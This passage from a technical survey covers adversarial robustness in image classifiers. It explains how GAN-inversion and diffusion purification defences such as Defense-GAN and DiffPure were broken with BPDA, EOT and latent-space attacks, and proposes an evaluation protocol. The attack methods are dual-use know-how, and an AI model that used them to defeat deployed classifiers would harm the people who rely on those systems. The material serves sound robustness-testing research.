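A projection removes this weakness entirely if the generator's range is thin enough. In the linear example, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the weights point in a random direction, only 36% of the weight vector's length still matters after projection, so the attacker needs 2.8 times the budget for the same effect. If the weights already lie along the range, projection does not help.

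The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest how much exact projection could help real classifiers. It guarantees at least half the margin for images in the range. For the ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, that would raise the perturbation needed from 0.020% of the image's norm to at least 0.30%, about 15 times as much. The guaranteed gain is only about twofold for the adversarially trained version and about 10% for ResNet-101 on SVHN. So the most fragile classifiers have the most to gain, but even 0.30% is about a twentieth of the 8/255 budget.

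Projection also shrinks the space in which an attack can have any effect, from thousands of pixel values to perhaps a hundred latent numbers. Ilyas and colleagues value the smaller space because it makes adversarial examples easier to find, which helps defenders who train on them. It also helps attackers, and the same researchers used this kind of search to break Defense-GAN. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still cites that result against Defense-GAN.

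## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Samangouei and colleagues expected Defense-GAN to resist adaptive attacks because an attacker would have to differentiate through every step of its search, but attackers soon found ways to avoid this. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR accepted in 2018 and found that seven relied on denying the attacker useful gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. In the 2019 version of their paper, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%.

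### Getting round the search loop

In their original evaluation, Samangouei and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the unrolled search with no limit on the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues point out that the attack fooled the most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. These rates are suspiciously low, because with no limit an attacker can turn the image into a picture of something else, so a working attack should succeed every time. Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling the search ruins the gradients.

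Their main tool for such cases is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write P(x') for the image that the projection returns and J for the classifier's loss. The projection is meant to return something close to its input, so the attacker pretends, only when computing gradients, that it returns the input unchanged:

∇J(P(x')) ≈ the gradient of J, evaluated at the image P(x').

The attacker runs the real search on x', computes the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction, and moves x' in that direction. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. Any differentiable function that resembles the projection can replace the identity.

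The substitute should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used one in the forward pass against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely. PixelDefend uses a different kind of generative model to move an image to a more probable one nearby, and its designers had also dismissed attacks through their loop as impractical. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

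Random starting codes cause a separate problem for the attacker, because the same input can produce different reconstructions and a gradient computed on one run may not work on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs, each with fresh random codes. The attacker only needs to know how the defender draws the codes, not the specific codes drawn.

An attacker can also remove the defence's search from the calculation. If the attacked image is a generated image, x' = G(z), an exact projection returns it unchanged. The attacker can then search over z directly, and each step needs only one pass through the generator and the classifier. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation.

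A BPDA attack takes much more computation than a latent search. Each BPDA step requires a full run of the defence's search, which took 0.68 seconds on Samangouei and colleagues' GPU with ten starts of 200 steps. At that speed, a BPDA attack of 1,000 steps would take about 11 minutes per image. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps of latent search in under a minute. Lengthening the defence's search therefore slows down only attackers who run that search as part of their attack.

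### Exact projection and the real search

Athalye and colleagues first assumed that the defence projected perfectly. Starting from the latent code whose image is closest to the clean image x, they minimised

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · f(G(z)),

where f is small when the classifier mislabels G(z), and the constant c sets the balance as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. This succeeded on every image. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the classifier without a defence. So an exact projector would have 0% accuracy against this attack, and would only force the attacker to use perturbations about 1.5 times as large.

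The alarm based on reconstruction error would not help either, because these attacked images have a lower error than clean ones. A defender could flag errors that are too low, but the attacker could respond by adding a little random noise.

The same images did not defeat the real Defense-GAN. Its search rarely finds the exact code the attacker chose, and the image it finds instead often has the correct label. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real search with BPDA, using the identity as the substitute, and reduced accuracy to 55%.

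The identity is a poor substitute for this projection, which may partly explain why BPDA did not do better. In the earlier linear example, with classifier weights in a random direction, BPDA pushes x' along the weights. After projection, its step has 13% of the effect it would have on the undefended classifier, while a step of the same length within the range has 36%. BPDA always moves the score in the direction the attacker wants in this example, but it needs a perturbation 2.8 times as large as a step within the range would.

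### Latent search with added noise

Ilyas and colleagues returned to the latent search and made it tolerate the defence's errors. Their attack looks for generated images that the classifier still gets wrong after a small random displacement. Let h be the highest score the classifier gives to any wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so that a positive h means an error. The attack solves

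maximise over z the average of h(G(z) + σu), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051,

where u is a random direction of length 1 and σ sets the length of the noise. It works as follows:

1. Search for the code whose image is closest to x, and start there.
2. Draw 100 random directions u, and compute the average of h over the 100 noisy images.
3. Take a gradient step on z that raises this average, minus a price for exceeding the budget.
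4. Raise the price if the image is over budget and lower it if the image is within budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, restart several times, and keep the best result.

The attack never runs the defence's search after the starting point. The random noise stands in for whatever error the search will make. This is a crude model, since the real errors lie along the generator's range and the noise points in every direction, but it worked:

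| Attack on Defense-GAN, MNIST | Search in the defence | Noise length σ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | none | 55% |
| latent search with noise | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 0.5 | 3% |
| latent search with noise | 200 steps, 10 starts | six values from 1 to 3.5, tried on each image | 5% |

The 3% figure covers all 10,000 test images. The 5% figure is harder to interpret because the attacker had six tries at each image and the defence is random. If each try succeeded 40% of the time, independently of the others, all six would fail on only 4.7% of images. So 5% accuracy does not show that a particular attacked image will fool the defence reliably. This matters to an attacker who has only one chance, though it may not matter to one who can submit several images.

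### Why better convergence helps the attacker

These results suggest that most of Defense-GAN's remaining protection came from errors in its search. With an exact projection, the attacker needs no noise. With 20,000 steps and 20 starts, noise of length 0.5 was enough. For the 200-step search, whose reconstructions vary much more between runs, Ilyas and colleagues tried noise of length 1 to 3.5. The two accuracies do not isolate the effect of search length, since they tried several noise levels only on the shorter search, but the attack evidently needed a wider safety margin when the search was worse.

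The convergence theorems support the same conclusion. The theorem for trained generators assumes a realisable problem, and an image that the attacker generated always meets this assumption. If the theorem's other conditions hold, it guarantees that gradient descent converges to the attacker's code, so the defence passes the attacker's image to the classifier unchanged.

A defender should choose the number of steps and restarts for accuracy on clean images, and get robustness from something other than a poor search. A poor search also mislabels clean images, and its errors are largely random, so an attacker can average over them.

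Ilyas and colleagues also report a case in which the search errors did protect the classifier. On CelebA faces, they looked for pairs of latent codes whose images were nearly identical but got different labels from a gender classifier, aiming for an ℓ2 distance of at most about 1.6. Of the pairs that met the distance limit, 57% got different labels, but none did when the images went through the complete defence, including the search. Their results table still lists 0% accuracy for the defended classifier under this attack, presumably from classifying the generated images directly.

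The CelebA attack did not include the added noise. It therefore resembles Athalye and colleagues' first attack on MNIST, which also failed against the real search but succeeded once they added noise. The CelebA result is not evidence that inversion is safer on faces. It does show that adversarial examples in the generator's range can fail against the deployed system, so an evaluation has to run its images through the whole pipeline.

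### How large the budget was

The limit of 0.0051 is an ℓ2 norm divided by the number of pixels, so for a 784-pixel image it corresponds to a total ℓ2 norm of 4.0. In the main text, Athalye and colleagues describe their measure ambiguously, as a root-mean-square distortion normalised by the number of pixels. But their appendix equates 0.0019 with an unnormalised norm of 1.45, and 1.45 / 784 is 0.0019. Reading 0.0051 as an ordinary root-mean-square change per pixel would give a total norm of 0.14, which is 28 times too small.

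| Perturbation on MNIST | Norm ÷ 784 | Total ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| average needed to fool the undefended classifier | 0.0019 | 1.45 |
| average needed against an exact projector | 0.0027 | 2.1 |
| limit in the attacks on the real Defense-GAN | 0.0051 | 4.0 |
| Ilyas and colleagues' tests of their own adversarial training | 0.0019 and 0.0032 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, at most | 0.0107 | 8.4 |

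Ilyas and colleagues therefore attacked Defense-GAN with a budget 1.6 to 2.7 times as large as those they used to test their own classifier. They reasonably took this budget from Athalye and colleagues to make the results comparable, but the 3% cannot be fairly compared with the robust accuracies of their own adversarially trained classifier. Neither paper gives Defense-GAN's accuracy under the noisy latent search at a budget of 1.5 or 2.5.

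The papers also disagree on whether 0.0051 was the average or the maximum perturbation in Athalye and colleagues' attack. Ilyas and colleagues write that they used the average as their own maximum, which would put a tighter limit on their attack. Athalye and colleagues' appendix describes 0.0051 as the maximum over successful attacks. In either case, the later attack was allowed no larger perturbations than the earlier one.

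A change with an ℓ2 norm of 4.0 is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. On a 28 × 28 digit, that makes a short stroke, which can close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9. If the attacked image now shows a 9, a classifier that returns "9" has made no mistake. *MAD-VAE* (Morlock and Wang, 2020) raises this objection to attacks that search a latent space. It shows a digit that such an attack turned into what looks like a different digit, with a change of 3.82 in the ℓ2 norm, and reports many more such cases.

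Morlock and Wang tested Defense-VAE, which cleans an image with a single pass through an autoencoder instead of a search. Its accuracy was 96% to 98% under six standard attacks but 34% under Ilyas and colleagues' latent attack, where an image counted as safe only if it survived every noise level. Morlock and Wang's improved versions did better than Defense-VAE under the standard attacks but worse under the latent attack, at 27% to 33%. They suspect the drop occurred because some digits changed class, but they did not count how many.

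The objection is sound, so some of the 97% of attacks counted as successful against Defense-GAN probably did not cause real errors. But the defence probably still fails, because the attack needed an average norm of only 2.1 against an exact projector. Real changes of digit should be much rarer at that norm, although some of the successes may still be ambiguous images.

An ℓ∞ budget would rule out many of the disputed cases. With a limit of 0.3, no pixel can go from black to white, so an attacker can't draw a solid new stroke. But it would also exclude most perturbed images that lie exactly in the generator's range, so the attacker would have to use images close to that range.

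### Other defences that optimise at test time

Defense-GAN belongs to a larger family of defences that run an optimisation on every input before classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine later ones. They list Defense-GAN as a member of the family but did not test it. These are five of their results on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

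| How the defence changes the input | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier without the defence | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 70% | 34% | 0% | 176× |
| minimises a self-supervised loss | 51% | 4% | 0% | 518× |
| lowers a detector's score for "attacked" | 53% | 44% | 49% | 40× |
| restores agreement between altered copies of the image | 64% | 58% | 59% | 407× |
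| raises the loss summed over all labels | 66% | 61% | 63% | 46× |

In the last three rows, the classifier was already adversarially trained and the defence made it slightly worse. The first row is a real gain for a classifier that had no robustness, but adversarial training alone gives a larger gain and adds nothing to the time needed for each image. Croce and colleagues suggest that the approach could still be worthwhile if the defender's extra computation forced the attacker to compute even more. The latent search shows that GAN inversion does not meet this condition, because the attacker can skip the part that takes the most computation.

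Two of their techniques would carry over directly to Defense-GAN. Against the defence in the second row, they averaged the classifier's gradient over the images at intermediate steps of the cleaning, whereas plain BPDA uses only the gradient at the final cleaned image. Averaging pushes the whole path towards a wrong label. For Defense-GAN, this would mean averaging the gradients at G(z) after, say, 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps. Against the defence in the last row, they built the attack on a five-step version and tested it on the full 20-step version. This lowered accuracy to 61%, compared with 66% for perturbations built on the classifier alone.

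Croce and colleagues also found that AutoAttack, a popular attack tool, can inflate a defence's measured accuracy. By default, it returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking. If a tester builds attacks on a robust classifier and then runs them through a defence, most of the "attacked" images are therefore clean. One defence had 61% accuracy in such a test, but only 52% when the researchers also kept the unsuccessful perturbations, slightly less than the classifier alone.

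A defence can pass an adaptive evaluation and still be breakable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they studied, which came from leading conferences and nearly all included an adaptive evaluation. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

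One of their recommendations is to check that the attack's loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value always means a more successful attack. A tester of Defense-GAN might try to push the reconstruction as far as possible from the clean image. The reconstruction could move a long way and still show the same digit, so the attack could fail even with a perfect optimiser. Maximising the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the correct label avoids this problem.

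### A test protocol

These findings suggest the following procedure for a GAN inversion defence:

1. **State the budget.** Give the norm, the total size and the range of pixel values, for example "ℓ2 norm of 1.5, pixels from 0 to 1". Test several budgets, and include one large enough that accuracy should fall to zero. For latent attacks, have people label a sample of the attacked images and report how many have changed class.
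2. **Measure the baselines.** Record accuracy on clean images with and without the projection, and the robust accuracy of the classifier alone. The defence has to beat the classifier alone under the strongest attack on each.
3. **Transfer attacks from the classifier.** Build perturbations on the bare classifier and on other models, and run them through the defence, including those that did not fool the model they came from.
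4. **Attack the whole pipeline.** Run BPDA with the identity, BPDA averaged over intermediate images, and the latent search with added noise at several noise levels. Add a black-box attack that uses only the returned labels, since it cannot suffer from bad gradients.
5. **Vary steps and restarts.** Repeat the attacks for several values of L and R. If adaptive robust accuracy falls as the search gets better, search errors are providing the protection.
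6. **Average over randomness.** Use EOT when building the attack, then test each finished image on several fresh runs of the defence. Report how often it succeeds.
7. **Take the worst case for each image.** Count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack, instead of reporting the lowest average accuracy of any one attack.

The sixth step needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. Against two randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten runs, which leaves no doubt that the attack works. A defender who expects repeated attempts should instead count a single error as a failure of the defence. The two rules can give very different results for a search that starts from random codes, so testers should report which one they used.

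The protocol should not limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to break instead of one.

A tester should then look for signs that the attacks are failing for lack of good gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
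- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The original Defense-GAN results show at least two of these. Black-box FGSM lowered accuracy more than white-box FGSM did on Fashion-MNIST, and the unlimited Carlini–Wagner attack mostly failed.

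However, a defence can pass all five checks and still obfuscate gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined one such defence, which adds random noise inside the network. They used adversarially trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under PGD, adding noise to the weights appeared to raise accuracy from 51% to 61%. When they averaged the gradients over 25 runs, accuracy fell to 45%, so the noise had made the network weaker. They recommend adding this averaging (EOT) to the checks, but warn that even this may not catch every case. Athalye and colleagues had also said that their list might be incomplete, but many later papers used it as proof that a defence did not obfuscate gradients.

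### An adaptive test of the joint method

The joint method fits x' ≈ G(z) + D·c, where the columns of D are known perturbations, and penalises nonzero c. The extra term D·c can't absorb an adaptive attack if the attacked image is in the generator's range. If x' = G(z) for some code z, then that code with c = 0 makes both the squared error and the penalty zero. Any other solution with zero loss must also have c = 0 and generate the same image. An exact solver would therefore attribute nothing to the attack and return the attacker's image, as an exact projection would.

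The dictionary can even give an attacker new options. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the generator produces points on the horizontal axis, the clean image is (3, 0), and the dictionary has one column, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the label changes at 2.5 on the axis. Against plain projection, the attacker has to move the image 0.5 to the left. The joint method, leaving out the penalty, returns

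z = x'₁ − 0.75 · x'₂,

where x'₁ and x'₂ are the two coordinates of the input. The attacker can submit (2.68, 0.24), which is only 0.4 from the clean image. The method explains the vertical part as 0.3 of the dictionary column, subtracts that column's horizontal part as well, and arrives at 2.5. Plain projection would have returned 2.68 and kept the correct label. The correction that removes a known attack exactly thus lets a different attack succeed with a 20% smaller perturbation.

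A proper test would follow the protocol above with a few additions. The latent search should look for both a code z whose image G(z) the classifier mislabels and coefficients c such that G(z) + D·c lies within the budget of the clean image. The tester must then run the real solver on each result, because the penalty may lead the solver to a different z and c. In BPDA, the attacker should treat the proximal step as the identity in the backward pass, because that step sets small blocks of c to zero, where their derivative vanishes. Varying the penalty and the number of columns in D would also be useful, since a larger dictionary gives the attacker more to exploit.

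If the defender wants to identify the type of attack, the test should separately measure how accurately the defence does this. An attacker might try to mislead an investigator by leaving the label unchanged and choosing a perturbation that fits the wrong block of the dictionary.

Thaker and colleagues did not describe a test against an attacker who knows the defence, since their attacks targeted the classifier without it. The re-evaluations by Athalye and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues and Croce and colleagues do not cover the joint method either, and all three appeared before the version with a GAN.

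## Strengthening the classifier or replacing the GAN

If an inversion defence fails an adaptive test, the defender can train the classifier further to make it less sensitive to small changes in the image, or replace the GAN with a diffusion model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the classifier attacked images while it is still learning. Ordinary training minimises the loss J on clean images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget,

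Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where the sum runs over training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. In practice, each training step runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting images. With five-step PGD, training takes about six times as much computation as usual. Classifying an image afterwards takes no extra time, and a tester can attack the classifier directly because it has no search loop.

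TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, minimises the loss on the clean image plus a penalty on how much the classifier's output changes under the worst perturbation. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

Adversarial training protects mostly against the kind of attack used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations that kept 49% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 19% under an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 5% under StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly.

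### The Robust Manifold Defense

Besides using a generator to attack Defense-GAN, Ilyas and colleagues use one to train classifiers. Their Robust Manifold Defense searches for two latent codes whose images are close together but get different labels, and trains the classifier to treat the two images alike. The objective to minimise is

λ · max over z, z' of CE(G(z), G(z')) + (1 − λ) · the average of J(xᵢ, yᵢ),

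with ‖G(z) − G(z')‖₂ at most 2r + 2ε. CE is the cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs on the two images, and λ balances the two terms.

The limit of 2r + 2ε is the projection bound, the largest possible distance between the projections of x and x'. If the classifier gave every pair within this distance the same label, an attacker could not change the label of an exactly projected image. But no useful classifier can do this on a connected range, because the label has to change somewhere. Training can only move the boundary between labels to a better place or make the classifier less confident near it. Consistent with this, the share of close pairs in CelebA that a gender classifier labelled differently fell from 57% to 22%, and its outputs on such pairs became much more alike.

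The bound also says nothing about a classifier that receives x' directly, without a projection. Such a classifier still needs protection from perturbations that leave the range, so Ilyas and colleagues combined their method with ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST they proceeded as follows:

1. Train the classifier for 200 epochs on 40-step PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.
2. Search for 50 pairs of codes with similar images and different outputs.
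3. Take one gradient step on the weights to reduce the average difference, multiplied by 0.01.
4. Run five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times.

The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN. Too many generated pairs made the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts, sometimes so badly that its accuracy fell to chance.

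They report these accuracies under 40-step PGD:

| Training method | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| standard adversarial training | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| Robust Manifold Defense | 96.3% | 95.2% |

This is a large improvement for about ten gradient steps on generated images. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these steps move the classifier out of a poor solution, since standard training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but stalled at about 90% on the test images. If so, the generator may matter less than the change in the weights itself, and a useful comparison would be to change the weights randomly by the same amount.

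Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the classifier in the right-hand column by only one point, compared with 14 and 22 points for the other two, although all three were trained at 1.5. This is a reason for caution, because a budget increase that barely helps the attacker is one sign of obfuscated gradients. Ilyas and colleagues tested these classifiers only with PGD, and running it for 100 steps instead of 40 would not reveal the problem. The 96.3% figure needs to be confirmed with a black-box attack and with an attack that has no limit on the perturbation.

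### Dual manifold adversarial training

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin and colleagues train on both kinds of perturbation at once. The training images are 69,480 of their StyleGAN reconstructions of ImageNet photographs, G(w), where w is the style code. For each image, the method runs two five-step attacks and adds the losses:

max over δ of J(G(w) + δ, y) + max over ζ of J(G(w + ζ), y).

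The first attack changes each colour value by at most 4/255. The second changes each entry of the style code by at most 0.02, so the image stays in the generator's range. The table compares four ways of training a ResNet-50, none of which used the fog or ℓ2 attacks.

| Perturbations used in training | Clean | Pixel PGD | Style-code PGD | Fog | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
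| pixels | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| style code | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 51.4% |

Each kind of training gives little protection against the other kind of attack. Compared with pixel training alone, combining them lowers accuracy under pixel PGD by one point but raises it by five points on clean images and by about ten on each of the unfamiliar attacks. The results were similar when Lin and colleagues tested the networks on the original photographs instead of the reconstructions. Combined training reached 74.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 71.1% for pixel training, and 34.6% under pixel PGD, compared with 37.3%.

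The style-code column matters most to a defender who wants to keep a projection, since an attacker who knows the defence can submit images from the generator's range. Training on the style code alone does best there, but its 27.5% accuracy is still low. Lin and colleagues also gave their images straight to the classifier, without projecting them first, so the figure does not measure the full defence. The combined method is best seen as a better form of adversarial training that needs the generator only during training.

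### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues keep the classifier as it is and replace the GAN. Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. It does not start from pure noise but from a noisy version of the input:

1. Compute √α · x' + √(1 − α) · n, where n is Gaussian noise and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains.
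2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level down to zero. Each step removes some of the noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, diffusion purification usually runs a tenth of the full noising process and then takes 100 denoising steps. With the standard noise schedule, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is more than five times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the noise masks the perturbation but leaves the broad shapes visible. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the object, so clean accuracy falls steadily while robust accuracy rises and then falls.

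DiffPure avoids two of the GAN's problems. It does not search for a latent code, so it needs no restarts and cannot start in the wrong place or stop at the wrong digit. Diffusion models also cover varied collections of images better than GANs, which can collapse onto a few styles. But the defender gives up the GAN's thin range. A diffusion model's output can vary in far more directions than the output of a generator with 100 latent numbers, and no projection bound limits where it can go.

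The theory is correspondingly weak. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, and that, with high probability, the purified image lies within a certain distance of the clean one. This bound is the perturbation's norm, ‖δ‖₂, plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is never smaller than the perturbation and cannot show that the method removes any of it. On CIFAR-10, one of the extra terms is more than 13, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of at most about 1.7. Neither theorem guarantees anything about the label the classifier assigns.

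### DiffPure against StyleGAN inversion

Nie and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons with GAN inversion. They tested DiffPure and three StyleGAN2 inversions that use the larger W+ latent space, placing each in front of classifiers for CelebA-HQ faces. The attacker used BPDA with averaging over random runs (EOT) and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

| Purifier | Eyeglasses, clean | Eyeglasses, attacked | Smiling, clean | Smiling, attacked |
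|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, 500-step search | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder then 500 steps | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder alone | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

The inversions that search for a close match do best on clean faces and worst on attacked ones, as expected if they reproduce the perturbation. DiffPure does best on attacked faces but scores a few points lower on clean ones.

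However, the attack probably exaggerates these differences, because BPDA assumes that a defense's output resembles its input. This assumption fits a search that closely reconstructs the input much better than it fits an encoder or a diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) makes this point about diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images substantially, and finds BPDA much less effective against them than against simple filters. An attacker can also differentiate directly through an encoder and generator, which should be a stronger attack than BPDA.

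### How the first robustness figures fell

A purifier with 100 steps is hard to attack for the same reasons as Defense-GAN's search. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists these as vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce memory use with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time instead of storing every step. Using these gradients in AutoAttack, they measured 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture in their comparison.

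The method is exact only if the numerical solver is accurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a simpler approach. Because a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, the attacker can build a short version of the purifier that fits in memory, differentiate through it, and test the resulting image on the full version. All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the same type of classifier:

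| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone, then transferred | 89.6% |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, gradients through the short version | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, gradients through the short version | 46.8% |

The measured robustness of one defence ranges from 90% to 47% depending on the attack. The attack that gave 47% used 200 PGD steps and averaged 20 random runs at each step. With a larger classifier, Nie and colleagues reported 71.3%, but Lee and Kim later measured 51.1% and *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.8%. On ImageNet, the originally reported figure fell less, from 40.9% to 38.7% at a budget of 4/255.

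Much of the accuracy that remains under attack comes from the random noise. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists accuracies of 17% and 5% for two diffusion purifiers under a short BPDA attack with the randomness fixed.

Lee and Kim also found that keeping a purifier's output close to its input lowers robust accuracy. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers the denoising towards the input image. Without steering, it had 88% clean and 38% robust accuracy. Steering by squared error gave 90% and 24%, and steering by structural similarity gave 94% and 7%. An inversion search minimises only the distance to the input, so it relies on the thinness of the generator's range to avoid this trade-off.

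A defender also can't expect purification to add to the benefits of adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two helped, but under Lee and Kim's attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 69% accuracy by itself, 58% with a diffusion purifier and 53% with one that added more noise. The purifier presumably blurs details that the classifier needs and gives it images unlike those it trained on.

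Some attacks also fall outside the usual ℓp budgets. DiffBreak limits its changes by a measure of perceptual similarity and makes smooth, low-frequency changes that are hard for denoisers to remove. *TARO* (2026) measures 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under this attack.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Lee and Kim built a stronger purifier that repeats the noising and denoising eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combines ten complete runs. On CIFAR-10 it kept 56.9% accuracy under their PGD attack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison, which had the same architecture and extra training data, kept 70.0% under PGD and 66.6% under AutoAttack. That network dates from 2021, so adversarial training can achieve at least this accuracy today.

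More recent purifiers have improved, but their evaluations vary in strength. PurSAMERE's own purifier uses no randomness and keeps 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200-step ℓ∞ BPDA, with 84.6% on clean images. BPDA overstated DiffPure's robustness by 35 points, so this result, which looks competitive with adversarial training, needs a test with gradients through the whole purifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses a more demanding test, 200-step PGD with 20 random runs. On SVHN, its strongest version reaches 55.9% under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 47.9% for ADBM. In Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained network had already reached 60.9% on SVHN under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, AMRM-Pure reaches 29.9%.

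On ImageNet, purification initially had a small lead over adversarial training. With a ResNet-50 classifier and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim's purifier kept 42.2% accuracy, against 39.1% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested, and its accuracy on clean images was seven points higher. Larger adversarially trained networks have since done much better than both. *ShapePuri* (Li and Kainz, 2026) lists 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.0% on clean images for MeanSparse, which removes weak features from an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L.

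Li and Kainz report a much higher figure of 81.6% for their method, ShapePuri, under AutoAttack at 4/255, which they describe as the first above 80%. During training, ShapePuri brightens the main object in attacked images using a map of distances to the object's outline, and passes other copies through small random filters. At test time, the classifier runs alone, without purification despite the method's name, so an adaptive attack would be ordinary AutoAttack on the trained weights.

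Li and Kainz do not clearly describe such an attack. They state that the attacking and defended models share an architecture, but that would also be true if the attacker used an undefended copy. The results look more like those of a transferred attack. AutoAttack lowers ShapePuri's accuracy by only 2.4 points, but lowers MeanSparse's by 18. Attack images built on a ResNet-50, a very different network, leave 83.6% accuracy, which makes them almost as effective as those built on a ConvNeXt-L. The comparison table also lists DiffPure at 73.0%, although Nie and colleagues measured 40.9% with an adaptive attack and 67.0% with a transferred one.

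Li and Kainz also used an unusual data split, training on 40,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and testing on the other 10,000, while the standard benchmark uses all 50,000 only for testing. The 81.6% should not count as a record for robust accuracy until someone attacks the finished weights directly.

### Choosing a defence

The table below uses the strongest attack reported for each defence. The budgets and datasets differ, so only rows with the same dataset are comparable. The three CIFAR-10 rows use the same classifier architecture, but the two ImageNet rows do not.

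| Defence | Dataset, budget and attack | Clean | Robust | Work per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 4.0, latent search with noise | 98% | 5% | 10 starts × 200 steps | label, if the search is exact and the margin exceeds 2r + 2ε |
| Robust Manifold Defense | MNIST, ℓ2 1.5, PGD only | not reported | 96% | one classifier pass | none |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | 92% | 67% | one classifier pass | none |
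| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, ADBM's adaptive attack | 90% | 46% | about 10 seconds | image distance only |
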